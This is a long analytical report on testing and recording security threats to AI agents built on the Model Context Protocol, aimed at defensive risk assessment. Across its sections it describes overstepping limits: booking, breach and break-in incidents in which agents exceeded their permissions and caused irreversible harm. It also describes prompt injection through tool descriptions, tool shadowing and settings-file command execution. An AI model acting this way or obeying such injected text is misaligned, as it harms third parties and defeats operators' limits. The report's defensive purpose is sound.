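Even a low success rate can matter if the attacker has many chances. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. Yet a tester who made 30 attempts would have about a 55% chance of seeing no successes (0.98^30). The assistant would pass the test more often than not, and then probably leak something within 50 real tasks.

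A hostile customer would have to send 50 tickets to get 50 attempts, and staff might notice. The scheduling supplier would need to write only one description, which the model could read again during every task. If staff process 50 tickets a day, a test with 30 attempts covers less than a day's exposure.

These calculations assume independent attempts, but repeated runs of the same case may not be independent. Liu and colleagues ran each of their 32 cases five times, making 160 runs per model. If a model resisted all 160 and the runs were independent, the upper limit would be 1.9%. If the five runs of a case always ended the same way, there would be only 32 independent results, and the limit would be 8.9%. The support company has the same problem with its ten tickets, so it would learn more from adding new tickets than from repeating the old ones.

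The percentages in Liu and colleagues' paper also do not fit 160 runs. In five of the six risk categories, at least one model has a rate of 98%, which requires at least 40 runs per category, or at least 200 across the five. The finding that the models were highly vulnerable still holds, but small differences between them mean little.

A success rate of 10% across a set of attack texts could mean that every text works one time in ten, or that one text in ten always works. In the second case, an attacker who finds the reliable text can succeed every time. Testers should report the rate for each text and pay most attention to the highest.

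Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. Qwen3-235B had the lowest success rate in MCP-SafetyBench, at 29.80% (73 of 245 cases), followed by Claude 4.0 Sonnet at 31.43% (77 cases). A difference of four cases is too small to justify choosing one model over the other.

In Yang and colleagues' tests, the success rate of tool shadowing rose from 53.3% (8 of 15 attempts) to 86.7% (13 of 15) when they added a defence called MCIP-Guardian to OpenAI's platform. If the defence made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur about 11% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The defence may have made the attack more likely to succeed, but 15 attempts per condition are too few to tell.

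### What coverage percentages leave out

Suppliers and researchers often describe a defence by its coverage, the share of a threat list that it addresses. Unlike an attack success rate, this figure may not be based on a test.

Acharya and Gupta found that no single defence covers more than 34% of their 23 attacks. They propose a design called MCPShield, whose four layers would in theory address 21 of the 23 (91%). The two exceptions are memory poisoning and attacks that push the agent onto an insecure channel. Acharya and Gupta state that nobody has built or tested the design and that its real effectiveness would depend on the implementation.

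The comparison between 34% and 91% is also uneven. The 34% belongs to MCPSecBench, which is a benchmark. The highest figure for an actual defence proposal is 30%. MCPShield combines four layers, three of which each cover 17% to 39% of the attacks on their own. A fairer comparison would also combine several existing defences.

A defence can be listed as covering a threat yet rarely stop it. *MCP-DPT*, which judges coverage by a defence's design and position, lists MCIP-Guardian as covering tool poisoning. When Yang and colleagues tested MCIP-Guardian, it stopped 2 of 45 tool-poisoning attempts (4.4%). Across 11 kinds of attack, it stopped an average of 17.9% of attempts. It looked more useful in MSB, where it reduced the average attack success rate from 40.35% to 28.69%, but it also reduced the share of tasks completed from 56.50% to 48.91%.

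Coverage tables can also contain mistakes. Zong and colleagues compare their benchmark with MCPSecBench and list MCPSecBench as having no tool poisoning tests, though it has one. Acharya and Gupta write that no benchmark addresses rug pulls, but MCPSecBench and MCP-SafetyBench both do. *MCP-DPT* gives ToolHive 100% registry coverage, but its own attack-by-attack table shows ToolHive covering none of the six registry attacks. An approver should check at least the entries that matter most to the company.

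Even a correct coverage percentage can change a lot when a list's categories are divided more finely. Suppose a product covers 6 of 10 categories, or 60%. Splitting one uncovered category into four lowers its coverage to 6 of 13, or 46%. Splitting a covered category into four instead raises its coverage to 9 of 13, or 69%, if the product covers all four parts.

Authors can have good reasons for such a split, as Shen and colleagues did in MCP-38, but the split does not make the entries equally likely or harmful. The support company could buy a product with 90% coverage that misses the threat to its booking tool.

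The company should therefore ask a supplier which threats the product covers, by name, and which version of the list those names come from. For attacks that put instructions in a tool's description, it should also ask for the success rate with and without the product, how many attempts and different texts each rate is based on, and how many ordinary tasks the agent completed. If the supplier doesn't have these figures, the company can run its own specification twice, once with the product on and once with it off.

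## Recording vulnerabilities and incidents

If a hostile description does get customers' details out of the support assistant, four parties could act on the tester's report. The scheduling supplier wrote the description, another company makes the host that passed it to the model, the MCP project maintains the code that both companies built on, and the support company let the assistant email any address. If the report reaches only one of them, that party may fix only part of the problem.

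### Whom to tell

Testers normally report a flaw privately to whoever can fix it, then publish it once the fix is ready. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Security Policy* asks people to report flaws in the protocol or its official software development kits (SDKs), the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, through a private GitHub advisory rather than a public issue. The maintainers check whether the SDKs for other programming languages have the same flaw, so that they can release all the fixes together. If the flaw is in the specification, they raise it with the specification's maintainers.

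The Model Context Protocol project also publishes reference servers as teaching examples. According to the *Security Policy* for that collection, the project does not accept vulnerability reports about them. A supplier that copied one into a product would therefore have to deal with any flaws in the copy.

| What the tester finds | Whom to tell | Likely public record |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in an official MCP SDK | The SDK's maintainers | An advisory and a CVE |
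| The scheduling server shows one customer's bookings to another | The supplier | A CVE, if the supplier or another authorised body assigns one |
| The host hides part of a call from the user who must approve it | The host's maker | A CVE only if the maker accepts that this is a vulnerability |
| The assistant can mail any address | The support company's own administrator | None, because this is the company's own setting |

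### When a flaw gets a CVE, and which CWE fits

A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in a particular product. Organisations called numbering authorities assign the numbers, and GitHub assigns them for the MCP SDKs. Numbering authorities generally give a separate number to each flaw that can be fixed independently, so one mistake repeated in ten products can produce ten CVEs. Vulnerabilities in hosted services can also receive CVEs, as EchoLeak did in a Microsoft service.

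Whether a flaw receives a CVE also depends on what the software's maker counts as a vulnerability. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, from a company that sells software security products, describes several AI coding programs in which hostile text could lead the model to change a settings file and so run an attacker's command. Only Windsurf received a CVE for this, because it made the change without asking. The other programs required at least one click from the user, so their makers did not count the flaw as a vulnerability, even if the user had no idea what the change would do. Given how people respond to permission prompts, the missing CVEs do not give an approver good reason to think those programs are safe.

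A CWE number identifies the kind of mistake. CWE-78 covers outside text that ends up in an operating system command, CWE-862 a missing permission check, and CWE-441 the confused deputy. The closest entry for prompt injection is CWE-1427, which concerns a developer's failure to neutralise input before putting it in a model's prompt. The fit is imperfect because no developer can yet neutralise such input completely.

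One flaw can fit several entries. In Windsurf, hostile text misled the model, and the program then ran a command from the altered file. Someone who recorded only CWE-78 would direct developers to the second step, and they might not fix the first.

### Scoring severity

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) produces a score from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker needs an account and how much data they could read. Version 4.0 rates harm to the vulnerable system separately from harm to other systems. Harm to other systems matters a great deal for agents, because a flaw in the support assistant might barely affect the assistant but expose everything on the customer-records server. The host's maker, who would usually score the flaw, has no way to know what each customer has connected.

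OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) adds this missing context. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8*. An assessor starts with the CVSS 4.0 score and rates the agent on ten factors, such as how much it can do without approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it remembers things between sessions. Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The calculation then has two steps:

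uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or no protection to 0.67 for strong, validated protection.

In one of OWASP's published examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running online assistant through conversation until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1, because the attack is difficult and does little direct damage. The ten factors add up to 6.5, and OWASP assumes a working demonstration and no effective protection:

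uplift = (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 4.98

AIVSS score = (2.1 + 4.98) × 1 ≈ 7.1

This moves the flaw from Low to High. OWASP interprets such a large uplift, which a CVSS score alone would not show, as a sign that the risk comes mainly from how the organisation has set up the agent. The owner should therefore shorten the agent's memory or reduce its autonomy before working on a patch.

This result depends on a debatable rating, though. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because its goal changed. Under OWASP's scoring guide, agents get a full point if they can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point if they can change only their own prompts or configuration. With half a point, the score would be 6.7, or Medium. OWASP tells readers to ignore small differences within a severity band and act on those that cross a boundary, so the rating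 could change what a company does.

AIVSS scores also differ less between flaws than CVSS scores do. In OWASP's ten examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands, while the AIVSS scores put seven flaws in the Critical band and three in High. The examples all assume weak protection, so real scores may vary more. Strong protection can even push an AIVSS score below the CVSS score, although OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor. Its example of tool misuse has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, which would fall to 6.6 with the lowest mitigation factor.

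CERT/CC has drafted a simpler companion, a decision tree that sorts agents into three levels: a constrained "copilot" that cannot run code, a "specialist" with autonomy in one area, and a "prime mover" that can direct other systems. Assessors may find it easier to agree on one of three levels than on ten separate ratings.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

CVEs and severity scores both start from a flaw in a product. In the GitHub demonstration, the server worked as designed, and the leak came from how the components were combined. A 2026 dispute raised the same difficulty about MCP itself.

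With the STDIO transport, a host starts a server as a program on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the program's standard input and output. The host typically reads the command for starting the program from a settings file, and it runs whatever that command specifies. This is harmless if the support company's IT manager wrote the settings, but an outsider who can change them can run programs on the company's machine.

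OX Security told Anthropic about this in January 2026 and published its findings in April. OX's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls it a "critical, systemic vulnerability" that developers inherit when they build on the official SDKs. The researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms. Their advisory lists 12 products with CVEs, five without, and 13 companies or projects that rejected the report, saying the behaviour was expected. OX also traces several earlier CVEs to the same cause, including the one in MCP Inspector.

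The headline figure of 200,000 vulnerable servers is weaker evidence. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw that Anthropic calls a feature*, OX extrapolated it from about 7,000 public servers it found with STDIO active. Having STDIO active does not mean that an outsider can change the command.

Anthropic declined to change the protocol. *Ox Security Report*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, whose author promotes a rival way of securing agents, quotes the company as telling OX that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat attributes the "secure default" position to OX's account and reports that the only word Anthropic put on record is "expected". Nine days after OX first contacted Anthropic, the company updated its security policy to warn developers to use STDIO with caution.

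According to the MCP project's policy, a malicious local server can already run code because someone chose to start it, and a client already has full control over any server it starts. The SDKs therefore protect neither program from the other, and the policy states that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". This answers only part of OX's complaint, because the policy concerns the client and the server, whereas in OX's cases a third party reached the settings through a web page or a manipulated model.

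VentureBeat gives a fuller argument for the current design, which is that anyone who can write the settings file is by definition allowed to run programs on that machine. On this view, limiting the commands would either break a transport whose purpose is to start programs or move the attack into the programs it starts.

If that is right, each application's developer must keep outsiders away from the settings. LangChain, whose software many agents use, took this view in its reply to OX. If OX is right, the protocol's maintainers should change the SDKs once, and developers would get the protection by updating. VentureBeat quotes OX as arguing that "shifting responsibility to implementers does not transfer the risk".

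The number of separate projects that made the same mistake supports OX's position. So does the case of Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers had restricted which commands the settings could contain, but OX got around the restriction by using a permitted command. This bypass also counts against OX's own proposal for a list of permitted commands in the official SDKs. Another proposal seems stronger. It would require developers to switch on a clearly labelled dangerous mode before a command could include changeable parts. STDIO could still start any program, so the objection that a fix would break STDIO has little force here, and developers would at least have to notice the risk.

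Anthropic could not decide the matter alone, because it had donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Linux Foundation in December 2025. According to the MCP documentation, the project's Security Interest Group shares the topic of STDIO process isolation with the group responsible for transports, so a change remains possible.

CVEs have been assigned to individual products but not to the design they share, so a scanner that looks up CVEs would flag an old copy of LiteLLM, which has since fixed its flaw, but not an application with the same weakness that the support company built last week. The company would need to write its own entry, such as "a web form can change the command that starts a server". It could file this under CWE-78 or under "Trust Boundary and Privilege Design Failures" in the Coalition for Secure AI's list. The second category fits the disagreement better.

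Anyone making such entries should check CVE numbers against the CVE record itself, because published reports can disagree. OX's summary gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same CVE, while its full advisory gives them different ones. VentureBeat includes LangFlow and LettaAI among the products with CVEs, but OX's advisory lists their CVEs as unassigned.

### Harm without an attacker

Both sides in the STDIO dispute had an attacker in mind, but an agent can also do damage without one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners include such cases under "behaviour risks", which they divide into four groups.

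| Group | Example from the guidance | Needs an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal misalignment and unintended behaviour | An agent misreads an ambiguous task | No |
| Deceptive behaviour | An agent conceals a vulnerability it has found | No |
| Emergent capabilities and unpredictable behaviour | An agent combines tools in an unforeseen order and makes a small error much worse | No |
| Malicious exploitation and behaviour | Someone uses prompt injection to get an agent to act without authorisation | Yes |

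An incident report that gives only "behaviour risk" therefore leaves open whether anyone attacked the company. The name of the group would settle it.

Lists of attacks, such as ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy, have the opposite problem. An investigator could record the first three groups in either only by treating the agent as the adversary and assigning it a goal it may not have had. OWASP's agentic list falls in between, because its "rogue agents" entry doesn't require an outside attacker.

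AIVSS also covers both software flaws and failures that may not involve one. In one OWASP scenario, a trading agent misreads an instruction, makes unauthorised trades and ignores commands to stop. In another, which OWASP scores at 8.3, a programming mistake leaves gaps in agents' logs. The AIVSS formula starts from a CVSS score, which an assessor can give the logging mistake because it is a software flaw. A misread instruction may involve no such flaw, in which case there is no CVSS score to put into the formula.

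Public databases also record incidents that don't involve a software flaw. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone about harm or near-harm involving AI systems, whatever the cause, and editors review them. The OECD runs a monitor that automatically gathers news reports of AI incidents. Both are useful for finding earlier cases, but they rely heavily on news reports, which tend to describe the harm in more detail than the agent's permissions or instructions. Neither can show how often a kind of incident happens.

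### Three public cases

In August 2026, Australia's cyber security agency commented on an AI assistant that a person had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agency classed the incident as goal misalignment and unintended behaviour.

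That label fits the assistant, but the gym's system may also have had an ordinary vulnerability. If it let one customer remove another from a list, it lacked a permission check, and a person could have exploited the same gap. The agency's advice to website owners, which includes scanning for vulnerabilities and checking users' identities, suggests that it considered this possibility. GovTech Review's account does not include the user's exact request or explain how the system allowed the change, so it is unclear how much the user, the assistant and the gym each contributed to the incident.

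The second case was more serious. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For the portal's operator, this was unauthorised access and therefore a security incident, whatever the agent's reasons. The word "breach" does not identify the cause. The agent might have exploited a flaw, used access that someone had left open, or followed a person's instructions. A three-month delay makes the cause harder to establish, because organisations often keep detailed logs for only a limited time.

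Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

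| Case | Five Eyes label | Label in a list of attacks | Evidence needed about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Behaviour risk: goal misalignment | None, unless the user meant to break the rules | The user's request, and which checks the booking system made |
| Medicare portal | Probably behaviour risk; also privilege risk if the agent had too much access | Depends on whether a person directed the agent | The agent's task and instructions, and how it got in |
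| Anthropic's tests | Configuration risk and behaviour risk | The techniques used, such as supply chain compromise, with the model in the attacker's place | How the models behave in the same tests without the claim that they are in a simulation |

The organisations that the models entered would record the test incidents quite differently. Their investigators would see a break-in and a malicious package, and could accurately describe them with the same ATLAS techniques they would use for a criminal's attack. Only Anthropic had the instructions and the models' output, which contain the evidence about the cause. Its conclusion is therefore a company's assessment of its own models, and an outside reviewer would need the same material to check it.

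### One record or two

The Five Eyes agencies' advice to manage AI security within existing cyber security frameworks supports keeping a single record for attacks and unintended behaviour. A single record is also practical because incident handlers rarely know the cause on the first day. A prompt injection and a misread instruction can leave the same log entries, since the agent uses its own valid permissions in both cases. If a company keeps separate records, someone has to guess which one to use, and a wrong guess may send the case to people who never look for the real cause. Many remedies are also the same for both. For example, narrower permissions would have limited what the gym assistant could do, whether or not its user or an outsider meant harm.

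Vulnerabilities and unintended behaviour need different work, which is one argument for recording them separately. For a vulnerability, someone has to identify the affected versions, keep the details private until a fix is ready and then tell every user to update. For unintended behaviour, someone has to save the instructions and the model version, then run the task again to see how often the same thing happens. There may be nothing to patch and little reason for secrecy. Another argument is that mixed records make statistics misleading. If the support company's assistant sends ten emails to wrong addresses by mistake, a board that sees "ten security incidents" may pay for protection against attackers, though none were involved.

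The arguments for separate records apply mainly to vulnerabilities, while the arguments for a single record apply mainly to incidents. A company can therefore keep one log of incidents, such as the support assistant mailing a client's statement to a stranger. Each entry can have an editable field for the cause, and the company can link the entry to a separate vulnerability record if it finds a flaw.

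| Field | First day | Three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A statement went to an address that is not the client's | The same |
| Outside influence | Not yet examined | Found: a customer's ticket supplied the false address |
| Software flaw | Not yet examined | None found in the mail server or the host |
| Agent's behaviour | Used an address from its saved notes | Did so again in all five reruns |
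| Evidence kept | Logs, saved notes, model and host versions | The original ticket as well |

The company should never change "not yet examined" to "none found" merely because time has passed. If the handler had written "no attacker" on the first day, the case would have gone into the statistics as an accident, and the false address might still be in the assistant's notes.

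## Keeping definitions current as the software changes

Someone who reads an accurate incident log two years later can still misunderstand it. By then, a new version of MCP may have made one threat impossible and created another, and the publisher of a threat list may have reused an old code for a different risk.

### What each revision of MCP changed

The July 2026 specification was the fifth since November 2024, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). A new one has appeared about every five months on average. The official changelogs list protocol changes but rarely name threats, so the last two columns below rely partly on judgement.

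| Revision | Security assumption that changed | Definitions that became narrower or obsolete | Definitions that became necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None (first version) | None | None |
| March 2025 | Clients and servers have common rules for authorization | Missing authorization, once a gap in the protocol, becomes a fault in particular servers | Breaches of those rules, such as token passthrough; false labels on tools |
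| June 2025 | Servers no longer issue access tokens, and each token is for one server | Theft of tokens by a malicious server; any threat from batched messages | Servers that ask users for information they should not have |
| November 2025 | A client can identify itself with a web document and request permissions gradually | Excessive permissions at the first login | Client impersonation; misleading links from servers |
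| July 2026 | The protocol no longer keeps sessions | Session hijacking, now limited to older versions; confusion between login services | State handle hijacking; mismatched headers; leaks through shared caches |

According to its changelog, the March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added the protocol's first comprehensive authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1. It also added annotations that let a server's author label a tool as read-only or destructive. A malicious author could label a tool that deletes files as read-only. The label would mislead whoever approves the tool's use without giving the model any instructions, so a definition of tool poisoning that requires instructions would not cover this.

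The June 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) moved the handling of logins and tokens from MCP servers to a separate authorization server (Parecki, 2025). It also required clients to state which server a token is for, to prevent a malicious server from obtaining tokens meant for another (Model Context Protocol, 2025). This attack now works only if a client or authorization server breaks the rules. The revision also introduced elicitation, which lets a server ask the user for information during a task. A dishonest server could use it to ask for a password. Older definitions did not cover this because servers had no such channel.

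The March revision added message batching, and the June revision removed it 84 days later. A threat entry about batched messages would have been out of date before most publishers could review it.

According to its November 2025 changelog, the Model Context Protocol added a way for clients to request extra permissions only when a task needs them. It also let servers send users to a web address to provide information, and gave servers more control over sampling, which lets a server request generated text from the host's model. Eight months later, the maintainers marked sampling for removal.

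### Why session hijacking needed more than a new name

The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol is its largest revision since launch, according to its maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers used to recognise a continuing connection by a session identifier in a message header. Servers that need to remember something now use state handles instead. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another.

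A session identifier travelled outside the model's context, but a state handle sits in the same context as customers' tickets and other servers' tool descriptions. Hostile text in that context might influence where the model sends the handle. State handle hijacking can thus overlap with prompt injection in a way that session hijacking normally did not, so a company can't update its old records just by replacing the old term with the new one.

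Only four months before this change, Shen and colleagues published MCP-38, which has an entry for session hijacking. The Coalition for Secure AI's paper has a similar problem. In the GitHub task *Update MCP Security Whitepaper for 2026-07-28*, imolloy asks for a review of the paper's guidance on sessions.

The changes in the Model Context Protocol's July changelog also affect people who inspect traffic or tool lists. Requests to remote servers now repeat the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can decide whether to allow a call without reading the whole message. If the header named a harmless tool and the message named a different one, the gateway could approve the wrong call. The specification has an error code for such mismatches, but a server has to check for them.

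Servers must also specify how long a tool list stays fresh and whether shared systems may keep a copy. A server that wrongly marks a private resource as public could expose one user's data to another. A client that uses a stored tool list may also not notice a rug pull immediately.

*The 2026-07-28 MCP Spec*, a developer's checklist by Gustavo, lists request routing and caching among the security properties that the revision affects. Gustavo adds that a server that correctly follows the November 2025 version is not broken. The support company needs different definitions for such a server but need not treat its age as a vulnerability.

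### Why old and new versions run side by side

On the day the new specification came out, the maintainers released updated software kits for four programming languages, but developers still had to adopt them, and Anthropic was still adding support across its own products. According to the release note for the candidate version, reproduced on the tracking page *MCP*, the previous version might remain in use for an undetermined time.

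The protocol allows a client to use different versions with different servers. Each request under the new rules includes its version, and a server that does not support that version returns an error. A client can also check which versions a server supports. The support assistant could therefore use the July 2026 rules with the scheduling server and the November 2025 rules with the records server. Session hijacking would then be obsolete for the scheduling server but still a threat for the records server, so the company should record which version it uses with each server.

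Features can also remain in the specification after the decision to remove them. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), the July revision introduced the first formal policy on removals, which keeps deprecated features for at least twelve months. Sampling will therefore stay until at least July 2027. The delay gives developers time to change their software, but maintainers of threat lists must keep entries for features that new products should avoid.

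### How the same code came to mean another risk

Threat lists also change when their publishers reconsider them. OWASP released a new top ten for language model applications on 4 August 2026, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that OWASP kept all ten categories but changed the rank of eight. Each category's code is based on its rank, so eight codes now refer to different risks.

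| Code | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | Prompt Injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | Sensitive Information Disclosure |
| LLM03 | Supply Chain | Excessive Agency |
| LLM04 | Data and Model Poisoning | Supply Chain |
| LLM05 | Improper Output Handling | Data and Model Poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive Agency | Unbounded Consumption |
| LLM07 | System Prompt Leakage | Misinformation |
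| LLM08 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Hidden Context Exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded Consumption | Improper Output Handling |

Suppose an answer from the assistant contained an image link, and the support company's browser sent customer data to a stranger when it loaded the image. In 2025, an incident handler could have filed this as "LLM05", for improper output handling. Someone who looks up LLM05 today finds data and model poisoning, and might check whether anyone tampered with the model's training data. An older crosswalk that gives only "LLM05" would cause the same mistake in every record that relies on it.

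Renumbering is fairly easy to correct if the record has a date and the company knows which edition it was using, but a change in a category's scope is harder. System Prompt Leakage covered leaks of an application's standing instructions. Its replacement, Hidden Context Exposure, covers any context that users are not meant to see but an attacker can read back. If the support assistant revealed its tool descriptions, the incident would probably fit the new category but not the old one. The company could then record more leaks in 2026 even if its assistant leaked no more than before.

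A definition can also change while its code stays the same, which makes the change easy to miss. Prompt Injection is still LLM01, but Akamai, which sells security services, notes that the category's definition now covers a wider range of attack methods.

The order changed because OWASP, which still relies mainly on a community vote, now checks the result against incidents from public vulnerability databases. According to the security company Invicti, it used 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. Citadelo, another security company, reports that the incident data counts for 25% of the ranking. But as long as the codes follow the ranking, reordering it to reflect better evidence will keep making references to the old codes incorrect.

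### Years, permanent identifiers and change records

The simplest precaution is to include the edition in the code. "LLM05:2025" can only mean Improper Output Handling, and OWASP uses this form itself. But people shorten it to "LLM05" in emails, spreadsheets and contracts, and even the full code doesn't show where the risk went in the next edition.

A permanent identifier stays with its entry even when the entry's rank changes. In CWE, for example, CWE-78 refers to the same weakness wherever MITRE places it in its annual list of the most dangerous weaknesses, and MITRE does not reuse the numbers of retired entries. OWASP could also give each risk a fixed identifier and still rank the risks differently each year.

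A permanent identifier can mislead readers if its definition changes. If System Prompt Leakage and Hidden Context Exposure had shared an identifier, a reader might assume that a 2025 test had covered all hidden context, when the tester had tried to extract only the system prompt. A publisher therefore also needs a change record that states whether an entry was renamed, widened, narrowed, split, merged or retired, and gives the old and new wording.

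The support company could keep the same kind of record for its own labels.

| Company label | Change | Effect on old records |
|---|---|---|
| Improper output handling | LLM05:2025 became LLM10:2026 | Update the link to OWASP's list |
| System prompt leakage | LLM07:2025 became the wider LLM08:2026 | Move old incidents to the wider category, but do not reuse old test results as proof that all hidden context is safe |
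| Session hijacking | Applies to MCP versions up to November 2025 | Keep the label, and test newer servers for state handle hijacking |

### A change of name at NIST

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning shows how much can change between editions. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of its successor, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which moves from the AI 100-2 series to a new number, SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks on agents and has a new index of them, so that people can cite individual attacks precisely. This should make it more useful to testers than the more general 2025 edition. Comments are due by 18 December.

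The draft also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation is likewise now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The systems are largely the same. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and the US cyber security agency CISA, defines SI agents as systems that pursue a goal by acting on their environment, typically with a generative model and software that gives it tools. That would include the support assistant, even though it isn't superintelligent. Someone who searches NIST's new publications only for "AI agent" could miss the relevant guidance, so a crosswalk should list the terms together.

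### Attempts to coordinate

NIST has the broadest programme for bringing the terms and standards together. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published in January, asked for evidence about threats, defences and tests. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) followed in February and supports industry-led standards, protocols developed by open communities, and research into how agents prove their identity. Its guidelines will be voluntary. NIST also plans to take part in international standards bodies, though the initiative's stated aim of "cementing U.S. dominance" may make other countries less willing to treat its vocabulary as neutral.

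OWASP has linked its own lists to one another, and the Five Eyes agencies have called for shared, current taxonomies. These more modest efforts mostly make it easier to use several sets of definitions, without choosing one.

### What respondents told NIST

*Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review for the Technology Policy Institute (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), reports that over 80 organisations and individuals sent NIST substantive comments. The respondents chose to take part, and many sell security products or represent companies that do, so the number who support an idea doesn't measure how good it is.

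NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement among respondents that agents bring new threats and that existing security principles still apply but need adapting. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups also asked NIST to map new guidance to its earlier publications, which amounts to a request for official crosswalks.

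Most respondents who ranked the threats put indirect prompt injection first. Several, including the AI search company Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, wanted at least one fixed control outside the model. Others cited attacks that adapted to models' defences and got past them more than 90% of the time.

The disagreements were about what else belongs under "agent security":

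- **The most pressing threat.** The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, considers it to be the sharing of credentials, an old problem that needs no new kind of attack.
- **How different agents are.** Mackoul (2026), in *Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, calls agent security fundamentally different from earlier cyber security challenges. That sits uneasily with the popular request to extend existing frameworks.
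- **Scope.** Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, writing for the Future of Life Institute, wants NIST to consider large-scale risks and systems with many agents. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, warns that rules designed for one kind of AI can hinder others.
- **Identity.** Many respondents want each agent to have its own verifiable identity, but they propose rival ways to provide it.

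Two respondents, Anthropic and Microsoft, also told NIST that US federal definitions of "incident" do not fit cases where an agent that has permission to act causes harm. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on this subject in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists an update to the agency's incident response guidelines as future work.

NIST, NSA and CISA offered a narrower definition in October. An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, which separates these incidents from prompt injection. The definition is mainly for companies that train and evaluate agents, and it suits them because they can examine the instructions and logs. The support company could rarely apply it on the first day,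 because nobody would have ruled out a hostile ticket yet.

### Why agreement is difficult

The speed of change is the most visible obstacle. OWASP's agentic list took more than a year to write, long enough for two or three revisions of MCP at the average rate. MCP was revised three times between NIST's March 2025 taxonomy and the draft of the next edition, not counting a revision in the same month as the taxonomy. But most of this change is manageable if each definition lists the versions it applies to. For example, instructions in a tool's description have been a threat under all five MCP specifications.

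Better records do less to manage vendors' interests. The identity company Okta wants agents to have "first-class digital identities", and GoDaddy, which sells domain names, proposes a domain-based naming service for agents. Their proposals may be good, and companies that work on identity know things that NIST needs to learn. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that no single kind of supplier is powerful enough to dictate the framework at present. They worry more that once NIST chooses a design, every other company would have to build to it, giving the winner a lasting advantage. A threat list can reduce this risk by defining "an agent acts under someone else's identity" without naming the product or design that should prevent it.

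People in different jobs will still need different categories even if the protocol stops changing and nobody has anything to sell. A tester needs separate entries for session hijacking and state handle hijacking, a distinction a board member has little use for. Publishers can serve both by grouping narrow entries under broad ones, so that both use the same record at different levels of detail.

Adding incident data improves on opinion alone, but it cannot yet settle which threats are most common. Invicti reports that Misinformation ranked far higher in OWASP's incident data than in the community vote. The voters may have underestimated it, or the databases may contain an unusual number of such cases. Vulnerability databases are also more likely to record flaws in identifiable products, so they probably undercount leaks caused by a company's own combination of tools.

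No organisation has the authority to settle the remaining disputes. The MCP project can decide what a "session" is in its protocol, but not what other publishers call tool poisoning. MITRE and OWASP control only their own lists, and NIST's guidelines are voluntary. But Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts, government buyers and insurers to use NIST's standards as a benchmark for reasonable care, which would make the standards hard for companies to ignore.

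Companies can track versions and convert between levels of detail on their own, but the most serious obstacle is probably that no company can make its suppliers use the same definition as its insurer.

### Standardising early or waiting

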